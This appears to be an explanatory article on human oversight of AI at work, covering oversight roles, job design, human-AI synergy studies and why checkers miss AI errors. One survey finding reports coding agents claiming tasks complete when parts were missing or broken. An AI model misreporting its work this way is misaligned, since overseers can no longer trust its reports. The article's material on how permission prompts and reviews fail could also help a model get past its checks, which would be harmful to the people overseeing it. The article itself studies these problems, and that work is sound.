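# Human oversight of AI at work: job design and the productivity of human-AI teams

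## What is human oversight of AI at work?

Human oversight of AI is an assigned task in which a person monitors an AI system's work and can change, stop or reject it. Radiologists oversee software that reads scans, tutors oversee chatbots that answer students, and software developers oversee programs that write code. The person who does this is the overseer, whatever their job title. Organisations assign the task because AI systems make mistakes, because someone has to answer for the result, and in some fields because the law requires it. Checking takes working time and becomes part of somebody's job. It is an open question whether a single job design can keep output high, catch errors and still leave work that people want to do.

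Software development offers a detailed example of human oversight, because many developers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, which use tools to carry out many steps with little or no instruction between them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company, about what they do before, during and after an agent's run. Before the run, the developer writes a file of standing instructions about the project and sometimes a list of things the agent may never delete. Developer and agent then draft a plan, and the developer divides the job into pieces small enough to test one at a time. While the agent works, the developer glances at the log at most. Afterwards, the developer reviews the changed lines file by file, runs tests and asks for repairs, then reviews the code again because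 a repair in one place may have altered something in another. One interviewee approved every line this way, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

The agent also sometimes stops at a permission prompt, where the developer allows or refuses an action such as running a command or opening a file of passwords. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review code and approve actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss the harm from such an action, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code. In the same survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees, a year earlier and with smaller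 tasks, rarely did so. Both studies rely on developers' own reports.

### In the loop and on the loop

In this example, nothing happens at a permission prompt until the developer answers, but while the agent runs freely, the work continues unless the developer stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base a taxonomy on this difference. A human in the loop is someone without whom the process cannot produce an effective output, and Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. A human on the loop is more like a switch, because the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them.

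One system acts only when a person approves, and another acts unless a person vetoes within a set time. The two can look almost alike on a screen, and an influential scale of automation levels from 2000 puts them one step apart. But if the person does not respond, only the second system acts.

The same person can be in the loop for some of a machine's decisions and on the loop for others. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is in the loop for that decision. The car reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver objects, which puts the driver on the loop. In an emergency, the car brakes faster than anyone could react, so a person can influence the braking only by setting the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

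A person on the loop can therefore act at three different times:

- In real time, as when an operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and can step in at once.
- Afterwards, as when the university tutors whom Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed for three months each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant.
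- In advance, as when a person sets the limits within which the system may act. The brake settings are one case and the developer's deny list is another.

Oversight counts as real time, rather than after the fact, if the person can act before the output takes effect. A weekly review of decisions that haven't been sent out is therefore real-time oversight with a delay, while the same review a day after they went out is after the fact. The difference matters to the people who receive the output. If a student gets a misleading explanation on Monday, a tutor's comment on Friday that improves the assistant for next year doesn't help that student. Limits set in advance cover every case, including those that happen too fast for anyone to watch, but they only guard against problems the person foresaw.

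Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor an AI consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They therefore do not count routine approval as oversight. A clerk who must click "approve" before any decision takes effect is in the loop, but one who clicks without judging the decisions is only rubber-stamping them. This distinction is hard to dispute, although Baum and Laux leave open how large a reduction in risk counts as substantial.

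Baum and Laux also make the stronger claim that oversight is always a position on the loop, because a person whom the process needs is part of it and lacks the distance to supervise it. This claim fits many workplaces badly. A developer who reads and approves every line of code is a required step in the process but also exercises judgment, and Dhanorkar and colleagues count that as oversight, as most employers would. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, and they suggest adding an independent reviewer at another level. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) outline such an arrangement for radiology in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A radiologist reads head scans with an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance.

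### The ironies of automation

The difficulty is older than present-day AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, which covers industrial process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The two remaining tasks are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

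Taking manual control of a plant requires skill, which fades without use when operators spend their shifts watching. They then need that skill when the plant is behaving strangely. They also need to know what state the plant is in. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Overseers of coding agents have begun to use such alarms. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) set up "monitors for when my agents get hung or stuck in place." Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that the company installs a computer because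 it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the computer. The operator cannot retrace the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

In 1983, Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described a growing class of jobs in which operators had great responsibility and very little to do.

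Not all of this applies to current AI. The half-hour limit concerns events that almost never happen, while coding agents still go wrong often enough to keep an overseer busy. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that reported a task as complete when parts of it were missing or broken. These developers are closer to another case in Bainbridge's paper, a 1980 experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. As agents become more reliable, though, overseeing them becomes more like the plant operator's job.

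### The overseer's job as a job

Bainbridge's remedies were mainly better alarms, better displays and practice on simulators. A separate line of research in psychology starts from work design, meaning the tasks, relationships and responsibilities that make up a job and how an organisation arranges them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, argue that oversight is part of work design. An overseer who knows enough to spot an error and has the power to correct it may still miss it because they have no motivation to look.

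The classic theory is the job characteristics model, which Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, tested on 658 employees in 62 jobs. It has five characteristics. Skill variety is the range of abilities that a job calls on. Task identity is the degree to which a person completes a whole piece of work, and task significance is the effect of that work on other people. Together these make work feel meaningful. Autonomy, the freedom to decide when and how to work, makes a person feel responsible for the outcome. Feedback is what the work itself reveals about how well the person has done it. Hackman and Oldham combined the five in one score:

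motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Because the formula multiplies by autonomy and feedback, a job with almost none of either one scores low even if its other ratings are high. In an invented example with ratings from 1 to 7, a developer who writes code might rate variety, identity and significance at 6 each and autonomy and feedback at 5 each, which gives 6 × 5 × 5 = 150. If the same developer now only approves an agent's code, significance stays at 6, but variety and identity drop to 3. Autonomy and feedback drop to 2, since the agent sets the pace and nobody tells the developer which approvals were mistakes. The first three ratings now average 4, so the score is 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.

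In Hackman and Oldham's data, the score correlated at 0.58 with people's satisfaction with their own growth at work and at 0.24 with their managers' ratings of their performance (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The link between good jobs and good performance was therefore weak, and a correlation doesn't establish that good jobs caused good performance. These results don't justify assuming that people will catch more errors if their oversight jobs are more satisfying.

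The 1976 model leaves out workload. Parker and Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*, sort a longer list of work characteristics, the features of a job that affect motivation, health and performance, into five groups:

- Stimulating: varied tasks and skills, information to process and problems to solve.
- Mastery: a clear role, with feedback from the job and from other people.
- Autonomous: control over decisions, timing and methods.
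- Relational: support from others, work that matters to people, and contact with those who benefit.
- Tolerable: little overload, few conflicting demands, and little conflict between work and home.

Parker and Knight found this grouping in a sample of 1,107 workers and in a second sample of 709. In a three-wave follow-up, each of the five predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through an intermediate step such as finding the work meaningful. Their evidence on performance is more limited and comes from 108 employees whose leaders rated them.

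MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout* applies the model to a case of the kind Bainbridge described. A mining company automated its ore trains and kept more than 500 drivers in case the technology failed. It rarely failed, and the drivers mostly did low-skill tasks such as polishing the trains. Over half were dissatisfied, more than a third were bored at least half the time, and drivers said in interviews that they were forgetting how to drive. Although the workload was light, the jobs fell below the researchers' benchmarks on stimulation, mastery and autonomy.

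### Productivity, job quality and safety

Productivity is what a person and an AI system get done for the time and money they use. In software, researchers measure the time a task takes or the number of code changes a team accepts into its product. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an analysis in which organisations that used one coding agent accepted 26% more changes than those that did not. Such counts go up whether or not the code is good, and a figure for time saved means little if it omits the time spent checking.

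Researchers mostly measure job quality with questionnaires, asking workers about the characteristics above, and add records of absence and resignations where they can get them. Hackman and Oldham found that employees' descriptions of their jobs agreed fairly well with those of researchers who had watched the work (the median correlation was 0.65), so self-report is less of a weakness here than it might seem. The same worker can also report both a benefit and a strain. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half of all respondents both agreed that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

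Gaube and colleagues see safety as the reason for having oversight, and they judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Serious harm is often too rare to count in an experiment, so researchers can measure errors instead. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker flags. Managers often want more from oversight than safety. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as a way to hold a system to its technical and business goals too, whatever the system's level of risk. An overseer may therefore answer to one manager for speed and to another for caution.

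Comparisons of output or accuracy also depend on the baseline. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the pair does better than either alone.

Suppose that a person working alone decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, the AI alone gets 85 right, and the person overseeing the AI gets 80 right. The pair beats the person alone by 10 cases, which is augmentation, but falls 5 short of the AI alone, so there is no synergy. The overseer corrected 6 of the AI's 15 errors (a hit rate of 40%) but also overturned 11 of its 85 right answers (a false alarm rate of about 13%), which left 85 + 6 − 11 = 80 correct. With the same 6 corrections and only one false alarm, the pair would have gotten 90 right and achieved synergy.

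In a yes-or-no task of this kind, where the AI is more accurate than the overseer, the overseer improves accuracy only when corrections outnumber false alarms. If the AI makes 15 errors in 100 cases, the hit rate (the share of errors the overseer corrects) must be more than 5.7 times the false alarm rate (the share of correct answers the overseer overrides), since 85 ÷ 15 is about 5.7. If the AI makes one error in 100, the ratio must exceed 99. An overseer therefore has to override a more accurate AI more sparingly to improve its results.

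A trial that compares people with and without AI can show whether AI improves their performance (augmentation), but not whether the AI would have done better alone. Most of the evidence comes from trials like this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 review, pools 1,955 measured effects, but only 171 of them come with a test of the AI on its own.

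## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

On average, a person working with AI does better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. The main evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many experiments). It includes only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The search found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, of which 74 met the criteria. Those 74 papers contain 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, each measuring how much the human-AI pair gained or lost in one comparison.

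### The 2024 meta-analysis

The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or quality. In their preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) put the results on one scale using a measure called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average), with a correction for small samples.

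On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. The pair did better than the person alone, with a g of 0.64, or a gain of 6.4 points on the same test. The experiments therefore show clear augmentation but, on average, no synergy. If only the measured score had mattered, using the stronger of the two alone would have been better on average.

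Results varied widely between experiments. The table shows g for the human-AI pair compared with the better of the two alone, so a positive number means synergy. The last column gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Experiments | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
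| Person better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Decision tasks ask for a choice from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks ask for open-ended content. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives deepfake detection and medical diagnosis as examples of decision tasks, and summarising social media posts as an example of a creation task. The estimated gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Many overseers are in that position. An overseer who can only approve or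 reject an output has a decision task, while one who rewrites a draft is doing something closer to creation.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more than the type of task. Human-AI pairs did better than either alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

### Fake reviews and birds

The meta-analysis illustrates this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. People did better with the advice but still worse than the AI alone, so they must have overturned its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones.

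A person who couldn't tell good advice from bad could still reach about 69% by following the AI in a random 78% of cases and relying on their own opinion in the rest (0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 ≈ 69).

The other task was to classify photographs of birds. The AI alone again scored 73%, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. If people had switched at random between their own answers and the AI's, they would have scored between 73% and 81%. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 photographs.

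Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it, and the two tasks differ in other ways. For example, the AI's mistakes may be easier to spot with a photograph of a bird than with a hotel review.

### Limits of the meta-analysis

Most of the AI systems in these experiments are now obsolete. The search covered studies up to June 2023, seven months after large language models reached the general public, and few of the experiments used generative AI. The size of the average loss is therefore weak evidence about current models.

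The meta-analysis also covered a narrow range of workflows. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about that arrangement but weak evidence about others. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work helps.

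Most experiments also counted every error equally. In radiology or bail decisions, a few errors do far more harm than the rest, and a person who catches those may be worth having even if the pair's average accuracy falls. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point too. They also found signs of publication bias in the augmentation result, though not in the synergy result. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over the person alone, so the estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

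People don't always do better with AI than alone. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which 227 radiologists were, on average, no more accurate with AI assistance than without it.

### Field experiments on output

Results from studies of people doing real or realistic work tend to look more encouraging. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who got access to an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The paper also reports evidence that the assistant helped workers learn, which a count of resolved issues does not measure.

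*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba. It covered 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job, who handled about 2.56 million chats over four weeks in early 2024. Alibaba gave about half of them an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The agent was a human in the loop, because nothing reached the customer until the agent sent the draft, edited it or wrote something else.

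Agents with access to the assistant identified the problem 8.2% faster, but the whole chat became only 1.1% shorter, or less than six seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. That share is the experiment's closest measure of whether the solutions were right. These are the effects of having access to the assistant. Agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, so the effect of using them was larger.

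Agents whom customers had rated in the top fifth before the experiment got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues doubt that these agents trusted the AI too much, since the agents used it less than others did and were more sceptical of it. When they used it, they spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly, which suggests that the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well.

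At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran an experiment on product development. They randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on the GPT-4 model. Each person or pair spent a day developing a solution to a real problem in their own business unit, and experts who did not know the conditions rated the results. Compared with people working alone without AI:

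- pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher
- individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher
- pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI made less difference to pairs, and the gap between pairs with and without it was not statistically significant. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding proposal. About 15% of their proposals ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6% of those from people working alone without AI.

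*The Cybernetic Teammate* also measured how well people came up with ideas separately from how well they judged them. Everyone produced five ideas and chose one to develop. The AI raised the average quality of the ideas, but people who used it picked their best one only about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Their final proposals were still better because the ideas were better to start with. This is a warning for oversight, because output improved while the judgment that a checker needs got slightly worse.

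Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's report with either another person or an AI agent. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad. In the 40 minutes allowed, people with an AI partner produced 50% more ads per worker than people with a human partner. The per-worker figure divides a human pair's ads between two people, so a pair still made about a third more ads in total than one person with an AI.

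Human raters scored the text of the human-AI ads higher and the images lower. The human-AI ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them almost five million times, and found no overall difference in how often people clicked. The image result may not hold for newer tools, since the experiment used the GPT-4o model and the image generator DALL-E 3 in October 2024.

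### Why the two literatures seem to clash

The field studies report gains and the meta-analysis reports a loss mostly because they compare the human-AI pair with different baselines. The Alibaba and customer-support studies compared it with a person working without AI. None of the four conditions in the Procter & Gamble experiment had the AI working alone. The advertising experiment compared an AI partner with a human partner and tested neither a person alone nor an AI alone, so it can't show augmentation in the strict sense. In both laboratory and field studies, people usually do better with AI than without it.

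None of the four field studies shows whether there was synergy. The AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the Procter & Gamble proposals. Its unedited proposals might have scored just as well, or the proposals might have been good because of the professionals' choices and corrections. It is impossible to tell which without ratings of proposals the AI wrote alone.

The omission matters because augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI performs better than the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out that a person can then improve simply by always following the AI's advice. With the fake reviews, accepting every answer would have raised people's accuracy from 55% to 73%, while the people in the experiment, who used their own judgment, reached only 69%. Rubber-stamping would therefore have scored higher than what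 they did in a trial that compared people with and without AI. A gain in such a trial is no evidence that anyone checked the AI's work.

Clinical trials can have the same gap. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot customised for collaboration. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, those using the chatbot had diagnostic scores 9.9 points higher when the AI gave the first opinion and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. This is good evidence that the tool helps clinicians, but it doesn't show what the clinicians added to what the tool could do alone.

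The studies also measure different things. Laboratory experiments mostly measure accuracy on a fixed set of cases, while field studies often measure output or time. A worker can handle more cases without becoming more accurate, which is roughly what happened at Alibaba.

In some jobs, there is also no AI working alone to compare the team with. Alibaba's agents sometimes had to contact sellers or get approval for a refund, and they only handled problems that a chatbot had failed to resolve. Augmentation is the more useful measure for an employer when the AI can't do the whole job or the law forbids it to. But if the AI could do the job alone, an employer who measures only augmentation may be paying for a human check that makes the results worse.

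The laboratory results may also be too pessimistic because participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers had at least some conditions in which participants were told whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, it is hard to learn when to trust the AI.

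Average synergy was 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, where g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. These opposite results could be why the original meta-analysis found no overall benefit from explanations. However, the 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so some other difference between the studies may explain the gap. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback.

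Even if they are right, workplaces will not necessarily do better than laboratories. Employees have months to learn an AI's weaknesses, but they can do so only if someone tells them which of their approvals were mistakes. Without that feedback, an overseer with months of experience is in much the same position as the typical laboratory participant.

### What happens as AI improves

A person working with a strong AI can beat the AI alone only if the person knows something the AI doesn't and recognises when it matters. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers collect human and AI judgments independently and combine them with a statistical formula. So people often have useful information that an AI lacks, but they can still fail to use it well when they see the AI's answer and make the final decision.

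The October 2026 results of *AutoAnalysis* cover only generative AI and share almost no studies with the 2024 meta-analysis, but they show the same pattern. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not establish a trend, because the confidence intervals overlap and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Still, switching to generative AI has not produced synergy on average. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) also reports that studies demonstrating synergy are rare.

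In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This supports the suggestion that the three early experiments could not confirm. But it is only a correlation, and the researchers tested many without correcting for the number of tests. Another weakness is that AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. The analysis also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the models in use.

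Recent medical studies that also test the AI by itself mostly find that people working with the AI do about as well as it does alone. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians alone scored 29.0 on average, physicians with AI scored 33.6 and the AI alone scored 33.8. The AI raised physicians' scores by about 16%, but the study found no sign that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone. It used only five cases and five AI responses, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

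*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between AI-assisted physicians and the AI alone. The estimate was very imprecise, and the assisted physicians' odds of success could have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the AI's.

A group that includes the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel drew a stronger conclusion in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports their argument that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who corrects its errors will probably make the results worse. Their essay cites the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. The clinical review supports only the weaker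 claim that physicians add nothing measurable. The evidence that they do harm comes mainly from the meta-analysis, which included older systems and many non-medical tasks.

Medical Economics also notes that two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in AI companies, and that most of the studies the essay draws on used simulated cases. Simulated cases leave out much of what a physician might notice in a real patient, so these studies may understate what the physician contributes.

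On one writing task, however, physicians and AI together were rated higher than either alone. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a 2026 study at a single hospital, healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. About 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised scored 4 or higher, compared with 65% of the texts physicians wrote alone and 53% of those AI wrote alone. The result fits both patterns in the 2024 meta-analysis, since this was a creation task and the AI alone did no better than the physicians. However, the study used invented scenarios and measured raters' opinions rather than effects on families.

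People may still contribute for some time after AI overtakes them. The JAMA essay uses chess as a precedent. The program Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and an unaided person last beat a computer in 2005. By 2017, AI alone had also overtaken the best teams of people and computers. By that account, skilled people still improved the play of human-computer teams for years after computers had become the better players. However, many overseers never learn whether they were right, while chess players learn the result of every game.

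## Why do people miss AI errors, and what helps them catch more?

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A checker with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% catches 12 of the errors and misses 8. The checker also flags 5% of the 980 correct outputs, which adds 49 false alarms. Only about one in five of the 61 flagged outputs is actually wrong.

Now suppose a better AI makes only 5 errors in 1,000, and the checker is as good as before. The checker catches 3 errors, misses 2 and still raises about 50 false alarms. The checker still reads 1,000 outputs and somebody still has to follow up more than 50 flags, so the amount of work hardly changes. But the checker now raises about 18 flags for each error caught, instead of 5.

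The better AI is still safer. Even with nobody checking, it would let 5 errors through, while the first AI let 8 through with a checker. But checking now helps less, since it stops 3 errors instead of 12 for nearly the same effort. It can also reduce accuracy. In a yes-or-no task where every flag reverses the AI's answer, the better AI gets 995 outputs right alone but only 948 with the checker, who corrects 3 errors and reverses 50 correct answers. When an AI is this reliable, a flag should lead to a second look rather than an immediate reversal.

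A checker can cut false alarms by flagging only the most suspicious outputs, but will then miss more errors. To reduce both, the checker has to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The example also assumes that the hit rate stays at 60% as errors become rarer, but experiments suggest that it would fall.

### Falling attention and rare errors

The best evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. In the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did. If the checker's hit rate in the worked example fell in the same proportion, from 60% to about 45%, the checker would catch about 2 of the 5 errors instead of 3.

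Even trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. *The message matters* cites an estimate that radiologists miss 20–40% of breast cancers at the first screening, though rarity is only one reason.

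One explanation is that attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often their minds wandered. They attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Bainbridge saw a similar problem in operators who watched a display where little happened.

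Another explanation is that checkers adjust to how rare errors are. After a long run of correct outputs, they want stronger evidence before flagging an error, which psychologists call a criterion shift. An employer might reduce drifting attention with breaks and shorter sessions, but a well-rested checker can still expect every output to be fine.

Most of these experiments used images. Finding a false statement in a report or a bug in a program takes reasoning as well as looking, so the exact figures may not apply to these tasks, though people doing them probably also expect the next output to be fine.

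### Reduced effort

Even an alert checker can decide that a close look isn't worth the effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

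In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models missed AI errors as the result of a sensible choice. A recruiter sees an AI's recommendation and can either accept it or study the application, which takes effort C. The model assumes that studying always leads to the right decision. If a right decision is worth 1, studying is worth 1 − C, and accepting is worth the probability that the AI is right. The recruiter therefore studies the application only when that probability is below 1 − C.

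For example, suppose C is 0.1. If a recommendation is 85% likely to be right, studying the application is worth 0.90 and accepting the recommendation only 0.85, so the recruiter studies it and gets it right. If the recommendation is 95% likely to be right, accepting is worth 0.95, so the recruiter accepts, and 5 decisions in 100 are wrong. The better AI has led to worse decisions, though the recruiter behaved reasonably both times. In real life, effort doesn't guarantee the right answer, but Dell'Acqua argues that accuracy could still dip as the AI improves, then rise again when the AI gets close to perfect.

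To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so each one had a right answer. Some recruiters got no AI advice. The others got advice that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, and were told how accurate it was. The results cover the 32 applications that followed 12 practice ones, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

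Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3% of the time, compared with about 74.4% for those with the 85% AI and about 75.4% for those with the 75% AI. The one-point gap in favour of the worse AI could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point score that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the group with the worse AI did about 0.2 points better, which is borderline statistically significant.

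The difference in time was clearer. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the better AI took about as long, and those with the worse AI took about 10 seconds longer. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, because the worse AI made people work more, but the better AI didn't measurably make them work less than they would have on their own.

Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get better results from people by giving them a lower-quality AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the company would do better still without the recruiters. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, and recruiters who used it made about 11 fewer right decisions in every 100 than it did alone. Recruiters with the weaker AI barely improved on its 75% accuracy. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the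 two groups read nearly identical descriptions of their AI (the company was "very pleased" with one and "pleased" with the other). He is more optimistic that the result for time would replicate.

Collins is right about this task. The implications are less clear for jobs where the person knows something the AI doesn't, because these recruiters were told to ignore everything except mathematical ability. But a one-point difference that may be due to chance doesn't justify making an AI worse on purpose.

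These recruiters overruled the AI too often, like the people who judged hotel reviews in the previous section. Accepting every recommendation from the better AI would have made them 85% accurate, so inattention can't explain the lost accuracy.

### Too much weight and too little

Automation bias means giving an AI's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it.

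A study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, found that radiologists were far less accurate when they were given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The researchers had made up the AI's advice, so the study shows how people respond to advice they believe in, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

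People trained in AI can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. About 70% did. Those who got advice with planted errors scored about 14 points lower than those who got error-free advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice raising scores rather than bad advice lowering them. It also didn't include physicians who hadn't taken the course, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

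Evidence that contradicts the AI may not be enough to change a person's mind. In two experiments described in Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), an AI wrongly labeled some patients with a fictitious disease as highly sensitive to a treatment and the rest as not. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective for the patients labeled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, the treatment did nothing, and the doctors failed to notice. An earlier study found much the same in people with no medical training.

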